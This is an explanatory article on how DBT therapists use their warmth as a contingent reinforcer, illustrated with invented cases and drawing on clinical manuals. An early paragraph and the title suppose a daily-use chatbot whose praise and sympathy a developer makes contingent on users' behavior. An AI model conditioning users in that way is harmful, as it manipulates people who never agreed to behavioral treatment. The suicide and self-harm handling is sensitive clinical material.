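# Therapist warmth as a reinforcer in dialectical behavior therapy, and its use by AI systems

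## Reinforcement and dialectical behavior therapy

Dialectical behavior therapy (DBT) is a form of cognitive behavioral therapy that the American psychologist Marsha Linehan developed for chronically suicidal people. It combines accepting clients as they are with helping them change their behavior. One way therapists encourage change is by varying how warm, attentive and approving they are, based partly on what the client has just done.

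In an invented example, a client comes in upset about a housing hearing. When the therapist asks to go over the past week first, the client shouts that nobody in this clinic has ever cared, and gets up to leave. The therapist stays courteous but rather flat: "I want to help. Tell me what you need." The client sits down again and, after a while, says in an ordinary voice, "I'm frightened about the hearing. Can we plan what I'll say?" The therapist leans in and smiles: "Yes, of course. Anyone would be nervous about that, and it helps me when you ask me straight out." They spend ten minutes on the plan. The warmth and help came after the request. If they had come after the shouting, the client would have had one more reason to shout next time.

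A chatbot that someone talks to every day could work in a similar way. It also produces praise and sympathy, and its developer could make both depend on what the person does.

### The vocabulary of reinforcement

The terms come from the study of operant conditioning. *Contingency Management* (Higgins and Petry, 1999) describes operant conditioning as changing voluntary behavior through its consequences. A reinforcer is a consequence that makes the behavior it follows more likely, whether or not the consequence seems pleasant. If a teacher praises a shy pupil in front of the class and the pupil then volunteers less, the praise has not reinforced volunteering. A parent's scolding can reinforce mischief in a child who otherwise gets little attention.

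Reinforcement makes a behavior more likely, either because the behavior brings something (positive reinforcement) or because it removes something unpleasant (negative reinforcement). If a friend laughs at your joke and you then tell more jokes, the laugh is a positive reinforcer. Negative reinforcement occurs when someone ends a partner's sulk by apologizing and so apologizes sooner the next time. People often use "negative reinforcement" to mean punishment, but punishment makes a behavior less likely. For example, a dinner table falls silent after a guest's political remark, and the guest avoids politics at the next dinner.

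Two people can reinforce each other's behavior in a single exchange. If a child screams in a shop and stops when the parent buys sweets, the sweets reinforce the screaming and the quiet reinforces the buying. Therapists and clients can reinforce each other's unhelpful behavior in the same way.

Extinction is the weakening of a behavior once its reinforcer stops following it. Suppose a colleague often stops at your desk to gossip because you always look interested. If you stop looking interested, the visits become less frequent over some weeks. At first, though, the colleague may come more often and with better stories. This temporary increase is called an extinction burst. A burst does not always occur, but when it does, it is the worst time to show interest again, because doing so reinforces the more insistent behavior.

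Extinction alone does not produce new behavior, so therapists also use shaping, which means reinforcing successive small steps towards a target behavior. A host can do this with a silent guest by responding warmly at first to a nod, later to a short answer, and eventually only when the guest offers an opinion.

How regularly the reinforcer comes also matters. On a continuous schedule, it follows every instance of the behavior, as when a grandmother answers every time you call. On an intermittent schedule, it follows only some instances, as when a friend answers one message in five. People usually learn a new behavior faster on a continuous schedule, but behavior reinforced intermittently tends to last longer after the reinforcer stops. If the friend stops answering altogether, you will send many more messages before you notice.

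### Contingency as a number

Contingency is the degree to which a response depends on what the person did. A simple measure of it, for a therapist's warmth, is the difference between two probabilities:

ΔP = P(warm response | behavior) − P(warm response | no behavior)

The vertical bar means "given". Suppose the behavior is calmly asking for help, and a month of sessions is divided into five-minute stretches. If the therapist responds warmly in 18 of the 20 stretches that contain a calm request, the probability of warmth given a calm request is 0.9. If the therapist is warm in 12 of the 40 stretches without one, that probability is 0.3. Then ΔP = 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6, so calm requests make warmth much more likely.

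A second therapist might be warm in nine stretches out of ten whatever the client does. This therapist is kinder by ordinary measures, but ΔP is 0.9 − 0.9 = 0, so the warmth gives the client no particular reason to ask calmly. ΔP can also be negative, as it is for quiet requests when a family overlooks them but comes running at a crisis. In that case, ΔP for crises is positive. The value depends on both the behavior and the kind of response, so a therapist's enthusiasm can have a high ΔP while the therapist's basic respect for the client has a ΔP of zero.

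ΔP measures only association, so it can be positive even if the therapist is not responding to the requests. This could happen if the therapist is warmer early in the session because they are less tired, and the client also happens to be calmer then. A high ΔP also does not show that warmth is a reinforcer. Warmth reinforces calm requests only if they become more frequent because warmth follows them, which may not happen with clients who find warmth embarrassing or alarming.

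### Linehan's treatment

Linehan first designed DBT for chronic suicidal behavior and then for borderline personality disorder, as Koerner (2012) recounts in *Doing Dialectical Behavior Therapy*. People with this disorder have unstable emotions, relationships and self-image, and often act on impulse. The disorder affects 1.4% to 2.7% of the US population, according to the American Psychiatric Association's *Updated Borderline Personality Disorder Guideline* (2024). Many of the clients Koerner writes about had already been through several failed therapies.

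Linehan's biosocial theory attributes this state to biological vulnerability and an invalidating environment, each of which makes the other worse. Biologically vulnerable people react easily and strongly to emotional events and take a long time to calm down. In an invalidating environment, the people around them usually treat their valid feelings as wrong, exaggerated or sick. For example, a child who cries hard and long wears out its parents, who then dismiss the crying, and the child grows more sensitive to dismissal. Koerner notes that the proportions vary. A very vulnerable child may run into serious trouble with ordinary invalidation, while extreme and persistent invalidation can do the same to someone who began with little vulnerability.

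In an interview, the psychologist Shireen Rizvi, who trained under Linehan, says that people who grow up this way learn that only a very extreme reaction gets them attention (Rizvi and Rasol (2026), in *BPD Series, Episode 3*). ΔP is then high for escalating and around zero or negative for asking quietly. If the relatives give way only some of the time, the reinforcement is also intermittent, which would help explain why the pattern lasts into adulthood.

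Attention is only part of what keeps self-harm going. *Strategies to Deal With Suicide and Non-suicidal Self-Injury in Borderline Personality Disorder* (Prada, Perroud and colleagues, 2018) describes self-injury as a response to unbearable emotion that brings fast relief and can also bring more company and help from other people. The relief is negative reinforcement, and it comes even when the person is alone. A therapist's warmth can affect only the social reinforcement, so the client still needs another way to make the pain bearable, and much of the time in DBT goes to teaching one.

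Standard DBT, as Comtois, Carmel and Linehan (2025) set it out in *DBT Next Steps Clinician's Manual*, has four parts:

- **Individual therapy**, an hour a week. The client keeps a daily record of urges and behavior, and a ranking of problems by urgency decides what the session covers.
- **A skills group**, two and a half hours a week, which runs much like a class. It teaches mindfulness, tolerating distress, regulating emotion, and dealing effectively with other people, including how to ask for things.
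- **Coaching between sessions**, by phone and increasingly by text, within limits that each therapist sets. The therapist helps the client use a skill on the spot, reinforces effective behavior and, where necessary, repairs the relationship.
- **A weekly team meeting**, at which the therapists help one another to keep to the treatment.

The parts of DBT depend on each other. For example, a client may learn in the group how to make a request, try it on the individual therapist, and get a warm response. Comtois and colleagues count contingency management, the deliberate arrangement of consequences, as one of DBT's four main procedures for change, along with skills training, exposure to feared situations and work on thoughts. Linehan's original 1993 manual, *Cognitive-Behavioral Treatment of Borderline Personality Disorder*, has a chapter on contingency management.

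"Dialectical" means holding two opposed positions together and looking for what is true in each. The main pair in DBT is acceptance and change, and Koerner explains why these clients need both. When the therapist focuses on change, the client panics because earlier attempts failed, or feels accused of not trying. When the therapist instead focuses on accepting the client's limits, the client loses hope that anything will ever get better. The therapist conveys acceptance mainly through validation, which means truthfully telling a person how their feeling, thought or action makes sense. Rizvi gives the example of a client who goes silent in sessions. The therapist says the silence makes sense because other people have punished the client for showing emotion, then immediately adds that therapy cannot work this way, so they have to find a way for the client to speak.

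DBT as a whole has reasonable support for reducing self-harm and weaker support for other outcomes. *The Effectiveness of Dialectical Behavior Therapy in Reducing Self‐Directed Violence and Suicidality* (Maxwell, Holland and colleagues, 2026) pooled 12 controlled studies from ordinary clinics and found that DBT had an advantage of half a standard deviation on self-harm and suicidal behavior (g = 0.50, 95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.89). Results varied greatly between studies, and DBT had no significant advantage on suicidal thoughts or use of crisis services. DBT also does not clearly outperform other specialized treatments. In a Dutch trial with 204 adults, summarized in ReachMD's *Dialectical Behavior Therapy vs Schema Therapy for Borderline Personality Disorder* (2026), the DBT and schema therapy groups both improved substantially over three years and did not differ significantly.

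### Vouchers and warmth

Addiction clinics apply the same principle with a different reinforcer. In voucher-based contingency management, staff test a patient's urine several times a week. For each clean sample, the patient receives a voucher to exchange for goods in shops. In many programs, the vouchers increase in value as the run of clean samples gets longer. If a sample shows drug use, the patient receives no voucher, and later vouchers may be worth less.

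Higgins and Petry describe a trial that nearly isolates the effect of contingency. Researchers randomly assigned methadone patients who used cocaine to two groups. The first group received vouchers only for cocaine-free samples, while the second received them whatever the test found. Both groups received the same number of vouchers on average, but ΔP was about 1 for the first and 0 for the second. In the first group, 47% tested negative for at least six weeks in a row, compared with 6% in the second.

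Consistently enforcing consequences probably matters too. Higgins and Petry also report on 84 people with repeated arrests for public drunkenness, most of whom were supposed to face an automatic 60-day sentence if they skipped treatment. The authorities enforced this threat unevenly, and the groups facing it did no better than people who got the usual sentence. The evidence is weak because the researchers could follow up fewer than one in ten participants after six months.

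DBT therapists use their own warmth as a reinforcer. Comtois and colleagues compare the two practices directly when they write about clients returning to work or study. Such a client messages the therapist after taking a difficult step, and the therapist may reply with a congratulatory picture or emoji. Filling in job applications brings few rewards of its own, while having a job brings many, so the therapist's messages reinforce the early steps and then taper off. This is easier to do with warmth than with vouchers because warmth can serve as natural reinforcement, a consequence like the one the behavior would bring in ordinary relationships. For example, friends and employers also tend to respond well to a plain request.

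Warmth is much harder to administer than vouchers, and the voucher trials cannot show that it works as well. A urine test is either positive or negative, and patients often sign a contract that sets out the consequence of each result in advance. In DBT the therapist has to judge the behavior and deliver the consequence within a few seconds, while the client's reactions reinforce or punish the therapist in turn. Prada and colleagues give an example in which a client becomes very friendly as soon as the therapist stops asking about a recent episode of self-harm. The friendliness reinforces the therapist's retreat, much as the quiet reinforced the parent in the shop, and part of the weekly team's job is to notice this.

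## How the therapist decides which behavior to reinforce

A therapist has only a few seconds to respond to a client, so they have to decide most of what to reinforce beforehand. In the pretreatment stage of DBT, as Koerner describes it, client and therapist agree on goals and methods, and either may decline. Even someone under a court order has not started DBT until they commit to it themselves. The therapist then treats a behavior as worth reinforcing if it brings the client closer to the agreed goals.

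### Ranking the targets

Clients with severe problems usually bring more of them than an hour can hold. For clients whose behavior is still dangerously out of control, the therapist ranks the problems in a fixed order:

1. Life-threatening behavior. Suicidal or homicidal crises come first, followed by self-injury without suicidal intent, suicidal thoughts and talk, and finally the beliefs and feelings connected with suicide.
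2. Therapy-interfering behavior, which means anything client or therapist does that stops the treatment from working. A client may miss sessions or refuse to talk. A therapist may turn up late, forget to return a call or change the rules arbitrarily.
3. Behavior that seriously damages the client's quality of life, such as drug use or ignoring a medical problem.
4. Gaps in the skills the client needs in order to change anything else.

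Missed sessions rank above drug use because a client who stops coming gets no help with drug use either. A higher-ranked problem does not always take up more of the session, though. A client who had a strong urge to self-harm and handled it well may need ten minutes on that and forty on finding somewhere to live. Once the client's behavior is stable, the therapist stops using the fixed order and ranks the remaining problems case by case.

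The ranking matters for reinforcement because a therapist's interest can easily reward a client for talking about something other than the most important problem. Harned, Schmidt and Korslund (2021), in their training manual for the *Dialectical Behavior Therapy Adherence Checklist for Individual Therapy*, explain how to score whether a session follows DBT. One of their examples of a failure is a session in which a client who has missed three skills groups in a row spends nearly the whole time on an argument with a friend. The client may tell the story openly and well, and on another day the therapist would be right to encourage that. In this session, the therapist's interest would reinforce avoiding the subject of the missed groups.

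Most items in the ranking are behaviors to reduce, so the therapist also has to decide what should replace them. If a client misses group sessions, the replacement might be attending, or at first just texting beforehand to say, "I don't want to go tonight."

### Chain analysis

The therapist uses chain analysis, a step-by-step reconstruction of one episode, to find out why a client does something. Rizvi (2019), in *Chain Analysis in Dialectical Behavior Therapy*, divides the chain into five parts: what made the client vulnerable that day, the prompting event, the links that followed, the target behavior and its consequences. Harned and colleagues expect therapists to do a chain analysis whenever a high-priority behavior occurs and they either do not know what causes it or have tried solutions that failed.

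Nina, an invented client, has been in DBT for four months. At 9:40 on a Thursday evening she texts her therapist, "Therapy is useless. I'm quitting." At the next session, she blames her manager, who cut her hours on Monday. The therapist asks why she sent the message on Thursday and not on Monday. Rizvi recommends this kind of question because events close to a behavior often influence it more than earlier ones. Nina had texted at four o'clock on Thursday to ask for a five-minute call, and nobody had answered. She doesn't think she would have sent the later message if she had got a reply.

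| Part of the chain | What happened |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability | Nina's hours fell on Monday. She slept for three hours on Wednesday night. |
| Prompting event | At 9:00 p.m. on Thursday she sees that the therapist has not answered her text. |
| Links | She thinks, "She's sick of me." She feels ashamed, then angry. She rereads old messages for half an hour and thinks, "I'll leave before she drops me." |
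| Target behavior | At 9:40 p.m. she texts that she is quitting. |
| Immediate consequences | Her anger eases as she presses "send". The therapist calls within five minutes, talks kindly for forty, and lets her off the week's homework. |
| Later consequences | On Friday she is embarrassed, and she still has no plan for the lost income. |

When the therapist asks about consequences, Nina mentions Friday's embarrassment. Rizvi finds it typical for clients to mention a later consequence. A client who pushed her sister during a fight may talk about the harm to their relationship, even though she felt powerful right after the push and her sister backed down. Immediate consequences do more than later ones to keep a behavior going, and people are often unaware of them.

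Nina's message had three immediate consequences that could have reinforced it: relief, the call and the cancelled homework. The therapist cannot tell from one chain which of them did, so she compares episodes. While the therapist was on leave, a colleague answered a similar threat with a short, polite text. Nina felt the same relief on sending that threat, but made no more until the therapist came back. Another time, the therapist called but kept the homework in place, and the next threat came within two weeks. **The long, kind phone call is therefore the most likely reinforcer.** The therapist's phone log supports this. When she was at work, she called the same evening after all four of Nina's threats but after only one of Nina's ten calm requests.

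The therapist will now reinforce calm requests by answering the four o'clock text the same afternoon. If the client threatens to quit, she will reply briefly and courteously, and do a safety check if anything suggests danger. If calm requests become more common and threats rarer, her guess gains support, although she won't know which of the two changes in her responses had more effect.

The chain analysis also identified a therapy-interfering behavior by the therapist, who had left the first text unanswered. Koerner describes a weekly team meeting about a client who had hardly attended for six weeks and then casually reported a suicide attempt. One team member asks whether the therapist taught the client to communicate that way by not responding to milder signals, and another asks whether the team's impatience had discouraged the therapist from seeking help. Swales and Heard describe this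 pattern as part of many clients' histories. Therapists responded to suicidal talk with longer sessions, more soothing or fewer demands, which calmed things at the time but made the talk more likely later.

### Form and function

The form of a behavior is what it looks like, and its function is what it does for the person. Two clients can say "I can't do this" in the same tone but with different functions. Suppose Owen grew up in a family that mocked any sign of difficulty. He normally says he is fine and then fails on his own, so for him the sentence is an honest disclosure and a step forward. Ruth says it whenever the conversation gets painful, and for years people have responded by changing the subject, so for her it works as avoidance, whether or not she intends it to.

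The therapist might tell Owen, "I'm glad you said so. Which part is hardest?" and help him with it. With Ruth, she might say, "It is hard. Let's stay with it for two more minutes." If she swapped the replies, Owen would learn that admitting trouble brings more pressure, and Ruth would get to chat pleasantly about the difficulty instead of facing it.

The therapist can tell the two apart by looking at what usually comes before and after the sentence. She can also offer help and see how the client responds. Owen will probably take it and carry on, while Ruth may find another reason to stop. Sometimes a client is truly overwhelmed and has also learned that saying so ends the task, and then a smaller version of the task is a sensible next step. Making these distinctions would be even harder for a chatbot that has only the typed words to go on.

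*Therapy-Interfering Behavior in DBT* (Shaller, 2025) describes five reasons a client might not greet the therapist in the waiting room. One client may never have learned how to greet people, and another may come from a culture in which young people don't address their elders. A third may have been punished for being friendly. A fourth may know how to greet people but be too anxious, and the same anxiety may be harming their friendships. The fifth is a teenager who doesn't want to be there. Shaller would work on the greeting early with the client who lacks the skill and with the anxious one, because it bears on their own goals. For some of the others, it may be best to do nothing about it.

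### Validating what is valid

A behavior can make sense in one respect and not in another, so DBT therapists try to validate only the part that is valid. For example, Swales and Heard call self-injury valid in light of what the client has learned and the short-term goal of reducing unbearable emotion, though that doesn't make it a good way to reach the client's longer-term goals.

Linehan distinguished six levels of validation. Suppose a client walks out of a skills group after the leader corrects her homework. Her individual therapist could respond at each level:

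1. Listen with full attention.
2. Reflect back accurately what the client has said: "She corrected you, and you left."
3. Put into words what the client has not said: "I wonder if you felt humiliated."
4. Explain the reaction by the client's history or biology: "At home, a correction meant an hour of ridicule. No wonder you wanted to get out."
5. Explain it by the present situation: "She did it in front of eight people. Most of us would be embarrassed."
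6. Be radically genuine, which means talking to the client naturally and as an equal: "Ouch. I'd have hated that."

In the training video *Levels of Validation*, Linehan points out that nobody can validate a person they haven't been paying attention to. She advises therapists to use the highest level of validation they can. Harned and colleagues mark a therapist down for using level 4 where level 5 would fit. If a client's boyfriend has left her, a level 4 response that attributes her distress to past rejections makes ordinary heartbreak sound like a symptom. In *Validation*, Bell says more loosely that the best level is the one that suits the situation and the goals of the therapy. Bell also describes validation as a reinforcer for shaping skillful behavior, so it matters which behavior the therapist validates.

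A case from NHS Scotland shows how to validate a feeling without rewarding the act that followed. Bill's friend does not phone as promised. Bill feels let down and angry, concludes that the friend no longer likes him, and decides that only hurting himself will reduce the anger. The feeling of rejection is valid, but the conclusion about the friend is a guess, and the self-harm works against Bill's goal of hurting himself less. A therapist could say, "He said he'd ring and he didn't, so of course that hurt. We don't know yet why he didn't. You've been working on not hurting yourself, so let's find the point that evening where you could have done something else."

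The first sentence of the reply validates Bill's feeling, and the rest turns directly to the therapeutic work. He gets understanding for being hurt, which he could also have gotten by saying he was hurt. Harming himself does not get him a longer or easier session. But a therapist who said the same words with unusual tenderness, and only after self-harm, might still reinforce the self-harm.

*Wounded Healers*, in The Carlat Report, recounts that critics of this approach thought telling a client that suicidal thoughts make sense could reinforce them, and that some psychoanalysts warned that too much empathy was harmful to people with borderline personality disorder. The worry is reasonable, because Swales and Heard describe sympathy having this effect. But withholding validation repeats the treatment that, on Linehan's theory, taught these clients to escalate, and it may teach them to keep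 suicidal thoughts to themselves. The better safeguard is to offer understanding when the client first mentions distress in an ordinary voice, so that it does not depend on talk of suicide. The therapist can then check the daily record to see whether the suicidal thoughts become more or less frequent.

### Moving the threshold

The therapist changes which behavior gets the warmest response as the client improves. Harned and colleagues give an example of a client practicing how to act when ashamed. The therapist praises the client's clear speech, then immediately asks for another try with steady eye contact.

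The same thing happens over months. Say a client fills in the daily record on one day out of seven. If the therapist waited for a complete week, she would have nothing to reinforce, so she is openly pleased with two days. Once the client reliably manages four, she saves that pleasure for five and responds to two with a friendly "What happened on the others?" The client may give up if she raises the threshold so fast that nothing gets reinforced, but has little reason to go beyond two days if she never raises it.

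Sometimes the next step is for a client to do a task less thoroughly. Shaller describes clients who bring in a record only when it is perfect, and so often bring none. For them, a half-finished, coffee-stained record is an improvement, and an immaculate one may deserve less excitement.

The therapist also has to lower the threshold at times. What these clients can do depends heavily on their mood, so a request that was easy on Monday may take great effort on Friday. Koerner compares them to a boy who has practiced a high dive indoors all spring and freezes at his first outdoor competition. He wants to dive, but he has never done it in front of a silent crowd.

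Therapists can easily miss how hard something is for a client because of what DBT calls apparent competence. For example, a client says "That really bothered me" in a flat voice and feels as if she has screamed it, but the therapist thinks she is coping. The therapist then expects too much of her and gives her too little help.

If the therapist lowers the threshold only when the client is in crisis, the relief from demands may reinforce the crisis behavior. The therapist can limit this risk by still asking for a small part of the task and responding warmly when the client does it.

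### Where the choice goes wrong

The most basic mistake is a wrong guess about function. "Many, if not most, therapeutic errors are assessment errors," Linehan wrote in her 1993 manual, which Rizvi quotes. Rizvi describes a client, Barbara, who made little progress in more than a year of DBT. At their last session, Barbara wrote down that her problem was body dysmorphic disorder, a distressing preoccupation with supposed flaws in one's appearance. Rizvi had had no idea. Another client was too ashamed to mention a key fact about his self-harm until therapy was nearly over. Rizvi asks herself what question would have brought these facts out, and doesn't accuse the clients of sabotage. One therapist's recollections can't show how common such misses are, but these do show that a chain analysis depends on what the client is willing and able to report.

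Shaller warns against assuming that a loud client is being difficult on purpose or that a quiet one means no harm. Some of her quiet clients later admitted that they had been steering her away from a subject for a while. She recommends asking, even about small things. In one of her sample dialogues, a client says she forgot to phone for coaching on a bad night. Five minutes of questions reveal that she had thought of calling earlier that day and felt silly for needing help, which a reminder on her phone would not have solved.

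DBT therapists protect against a wrong guess mainly by treating it as provisional. If the behavior doesn't change, the therapist does another chain analysis. Early results are hard to interpret because an extinction burst can look like a wrong guess. If Nina's threats increase in the first week after the long calls stop, the therapist may have found the right reinforcer or the wrong one, and will need several more weeks to tell.

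A second error is to be fooled by apparent compliance, in which the client seems cooperative but does not change. Wisniewski and Ben-Porath (2015), in *Dialectical Behavior Therapy and Eating Disorders*, describe apparent compliance and active defiance as two extremes they often see in patients who have both an eating disorder and a personality disorder. Suppose a client pleasantly agrees to nine assignments out of ten and does two. If the therapist is warmest when the client says yes, she is reinforcing agreement, and the client will agree more often. Because both enjoy the session, neither has much reason to check whether the client is changing.

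Therapists' own discomfort can make it easier for them to accept a client's cheerful "It's going fine" without checking. Federici and Wisniewski (2026), in *Treating Eating Disorders with DBT*, say that DBT experts who are at ease with suicidal clients tend to avoid weighing people with eating disorders or prescribing their meals, while eating disorder specialists tend to be afraid of suicidal talk.

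Several DBT routines make this harder to sustain. The client's daily record shows what happened between sessions, and the therapist sets specific homework and asks in advance what might get in the way. Harned and colleagues also require the therapist to press for new behavior during the session, and they don't count talking about change or promising to do it as homework. For example, a client who has trouble asking for help has to ask for it during the session.

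Shaller suggests raising the matter at the start. In another of her dialogues, a teenager says that he took part eagerly in his last therapy but did none of what he agreed to, and that being told to do something makes him want to do it less. The new therapist thanks him and says they will have to discuss each time whether he is likely to follow the plan. This makes "I probably won't do this" a useful answer, and a therapist who wants real cooperation has to welcome it even though it sounds less cooperative than yes.

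The third error is to call a behavior dysfunctional because it is inconvenient for the therapist. A client who questions every suggestion is tiring, and a therapist could easily reinforce docility and call it progress. Shaller gives the example of a Black client who may be guarded with a white therapist, with good reason from experience. This can slow the therapy, but Shaller makes the therapist responsible for earning the client's trust. When a behavior bothers only the therapist, she says that the best course is sometimes to let it go.

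According to RWJBarnabas Health's *DBT Assumptions About Clients in Therapy*, therapists show the most care when the change they work for serves the clients' "own ultimate goals". So if a therapist cannot connect a target behavior to something the client wants, it probably should not be a target. The weekly team is there to check for that connection, and to notice when a therapist has chosen a target mostly out of annoyance.

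However, the team usually has only the therapist's account, and therapists are poor judges of their own sessions. Harned and colleagues report a study of 50 therapist–client pairs in which therapists and trained observers scored the same sessions for adherence to DBT. They agreed on 84% of items, but the therapists' total scores had almost no relation to the observers' (an intraclass correlation of 0.09, where 1 is perfect agreement). Trained observers using the same checklist came very close to the standard rating, with a correlation of 0.93. The study measured adherence in general, not whether therapists had picked the right behavior, but it is a good reason for a team to watch recordings of sessions as well as listen to colleagues describe them.

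## How warmth and attention are given and withheld in a session

A therapist has to choose the right behavior to respond to and then respond well, usually in the middle of a hard conversation. Linehan's chapter on contingency management also covers observing limits, which means that therapists are honest about what they are willing to do.

### Giving warmth

A month after her therapist stopped making the long phone calls, Nina breaks off while describing a row at work. "You just looked at the clock," she says quietly. "That hurt." The therapist turns the clock to the wall. "I did. I'm sorry, and I'm glad you said so. Go on about your manager."

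The therapist responds within seconds. Koerner expects therapy to work better when the client's problems and improvements show up in the session, where the therapist can respond immediately. If Nina had complained calmly to a friend on Saturday and mentioned it to the therapist on Thursday, the therapist's praise would have come five days after the complaint and would mostly have reinforced mentioning it.

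The therapist also makes clear what she is pleased about. "You did well today" at the end of the hour could refer to anything.

Turning the clock round is natural reinforcement, because Nina wanted attention and her complaint got it. Saying "That was excellent assertiveness!" would have been an arbitrary reward, especially if the therapist had kept checking the time. Similarly, when a client politely asks to move an appointment, the natural reinforcer is a new appointment. If the therapist praises the politeness but refuses the request for no good reason, the client learns that asking politely gets praise but not what they asked for.

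DBT therapists prefer natural reinforcers because other people can keep supplying them after therapy ends. But many clients have relatives who have never supplied them, so the therapist may need to suggest trying a new behavior with a kinder person first. Some useful behaviors, such as filling in the daily record, bring nothing pleasant for weeks, and a little arbitrary praise may be the only reinforcer the therapist can offer for them.

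Harned and colleagues mark a session down if the therapist reinforces too little or praises so much that it sounds phony. They also mark down a therapist who looks away while a client describes handling her boss well, or who harshly asks the client why she said that.

Warmth does not reinforce every client, and Harned and colleagues expect the therapist to find another reinforcer for those it does not. Suppose a client brings her homework three weeks running, gets delighted praise each time, and then brings none for two weeks. She may think the therapist will now expect homework every week, or will soon decide she can manage alone. The therapist could replace the praise with a plain "That worked. What's next?" for a month and see whether she starts bringing homework again.

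Clients can also fear closeness because it will end. In *The Many Layers of Complexity in DBT*, Marks (2022) describes a client he calls Jane, whom he treated while he was a student. Late in the therapy, he told her he had always felt she kept him at arm's length. She agreed. She was attached to him and knew the therapy would end soon, so she was holding back to make the loss easier. Extra warmth could make a client like Jane hold back more.

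Marks was using what DBT therapists call self-involving self-disclosure, which means telling the client how their behavior affects you. Koerner's example is a man who asks for favors in an angry, demanding voice. People avoid him, and his tirades stop them from telling him why, so he stays lonely and doesn't know the reason. His therapist asks whether he has noticed his tone. She says it makes her less inclined to help, and he would get more from people if he acknowledged that he was asking a lot.

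The therapist's reaction gives the client information that nobody else will, as long as it is sincere. If the therapist is only pretending to be put off, that information is false. Even a sincere reaction may be peculiar to that therapist, so it's worth asking the client whether other people seem to respond the same way.

### Withholding warmth

Suppose another client, Carla, keeps raising something alarming two minutes before the end of the hour. Each time, the therapist stays for another half hour. If the extra time reinforces these late disclosures, the therapist can try extinction by ending on time.

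The therapist can do that kindly by saying, "That sounds awful, and I want to hear it properly. Are you in any danger tonight?" If Carla says no, the therapist says, "Then let's put it first on Thursday," and they end the session. She withholds the extra half hour but still comforts Carla about having to wait. She also gives Carla a better way to get the time by asking at the start of each session, "Is there anything you might otherwise tell me at the door?"

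Soothing a client during extinction can be a problem, because the comfort may have been the reinforcer all along. This is more likely if Carla's disclosures continue even though sessions end on time. The therapist can then keep her words at the door brief and courteous, and be most sympathetic when Carla raises the subject early in the session.

The therapist also has to prepare for an extinction burst, in which Carla's disclosures become more frequent or more alarming for a while. She tells Carla about the change beforehand and plans with her team what to do if Carla says she is in danger, so that she doesn't have to decide while frightened, at the door, with the next client waiting.

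Going cool towards a client can be extinction or punishment. If the therapist withholds the sympathy that used to follow a threat, she is using extinction. If she has been warm for twenty minutes and visibly stops when the client insults her, she is taking away warmth the client already had, which is punishment if the insults then become rarer. Harned and colleagues class both a clear and noticeable withdrawal of warmth and an outright statement of disappointment as aversive consequences.

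They want therapists to rely mainly on reinforcement and to use aversive consequences only when the therapist cannot control what reinforces a behavior and the client is doing nothing else that could be reinforced. A client who shouts without pause might be an example. They consider an aversive response a mistake if the therapist could instead ignore the behavior or reinforce something better that the client is also doing. They also consider it a mistake never to confront a client's frequent hostility, or to laugh along with a funny story about a drug binge.

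Mild disapproval can help. One young person in *A Qualitative Evaluation of Young People's, Parents' and Carers' Experiences* recalled that an earlier therapist would respond to self-harm with an "okay", ask what to do better next time, and move on. In DBT the young person had to go through a whole chain analysis, and thought that having self-harm treated as something bad had helped them stop. Part of the benefit may have come from the analysis itself, which is tedious but helps people find solutions.

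Correction-overcorrection is a more formal aversive procedure in which the client repairs the harm and then does something extra. For example, a client who throws a cup in the waiting room might replace it and tidy the kitchen. Because the task undoes the damage, it is closer to a natural consequence than a fine would be.

### The client who was heard only when she threatened suicide

Koerner describes a client whose distress other people ignored until she became dramatically upset and said she would kill herself. The therapist's job is to respond regularly to ordinary expressions of difficulty with warmth and help, so that the client doesn't need to escalate.

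When the client begins to describe the kind of conflict that has led to threats before, the therapist says she wants to help the client get what she needs here without having to escalate. The therapist stays warm while the client talks about being hurt. If the client threatens suicide, the therapist becomes cooler and may interrupt. She points out that a threat means they have to assess the risk, which takes time away from the real problem, and asks to hear about the problem without the threats.

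A hypothetical example shows why the therapist needs to change both responses. Suppose the client escalates on ten of the twenty occasions when she is distressed and calmly asks for help on the other ten. At first, people respond warmly to nine escalations and three calm requests, so the difference in the probability of a warm response between escalating and asking calmly is ΔP = 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6. The therapist responds warmly to two escalations and nine calm requests, so ΔP = 0.2 − 0.9 = −0.7.

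| Pattern of response | Warm after escalations | Warm after calm requests | ΔP for escalating | Warm responses in all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the client is used to | 9 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0.6 | 12 of 20 |
| Cooling to escalations only | 2 of 10 | 3 of 10 | −0.1 | 5 of 20 |
| Answering calm requests only | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 0 | 18 of 20 |
| Doing both | 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 | −0.7 | 11 of 20 |

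A therapist who only becomes less warm when the client escalates takes away more than half of the warmth the client receives and gives her almost no reason to ask calmly. A therapist who also responds more warmly to calm requests gives nearly as much warmth as before. If the client then shifts to four escalations and sixteen calm requests, she can expect about fifteen warm responses in twenty, more than she started with.

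It probably makes sense for the therapist to respond better to calm requests first. That alone brings ΔP down to zero, and the client learns that asking works before the therapist stops rewarding threats. Koerner likewise wants warmth to be frequent from the start.

The therapist in this example still responds warmly to two escalations in ten. If those two are random, the threats will fade slowly, because intermittent reinforcement makes behavior persistent. But if the therapist responds warmly to the two most frightening threats, they are shaping more frightening ones. A conscientious therapist can easily make this mistake, because it is much harder to withhold warmth after a specific plan than after a vague remark.

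The therapist is right to respond when a client describes a specific suicide plan. During an extinction burst, a client who is making more threats may act on one, and a therapist who guesses that a threat is only for attention may be wrong. She therefore has to assess the risk every time, even though doing so gives the client attention. She can be thorough and businesslike in the assessment, take any safety measures it calls for, and become warm again when the client talks about what upset her. This will not completely remove the reinforcement. If the assessment shows serious danger, keeping the client alive matters more than avoiding reinforcement.

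### The 24-hour rule

Contact between sessions raises the same problem, because a long, gentle call after a client harms herself may reinforce the self-harm. DBT therapists therefore encourage clients to call before they harm themselves. *Reviewing the availability, efficacy and clinical utility of Telepsychology* (van Leeuwen, Sinnaeve et al., 2021) summarizes Linehan's advice to keep such calls matter-of-fact and about skills. *Psychiatric Times* suggests five to fifteen minutes for calls from adolescents, and also recommends "good news" calls, which reinforce coping and let clients talk to their therapist without having a crisis.

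Under the 24-hour rule, the therapist has no contact with a client outside scheduled sessions for 24 hours after she harms herself or attempts suicide. Psychotherapy Academy's *The 24-hour rule in DBT*, a training video for clinicians, gives two reasons for this. Contact might reinforce the behavior, and it is too late for coaching, which is meant to help the client find a solution to her distress other than self-harm.

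The rule has exceptions:

- Scheduled sessions go ahead, even if one falls an hour after the self-harm.
- The rule does not apply to adolescents, according to Psychotherapy Academy.
- A client who is badly injured or still in danger needs emergency help straight away, and a therapist who learns of this has to act on it.
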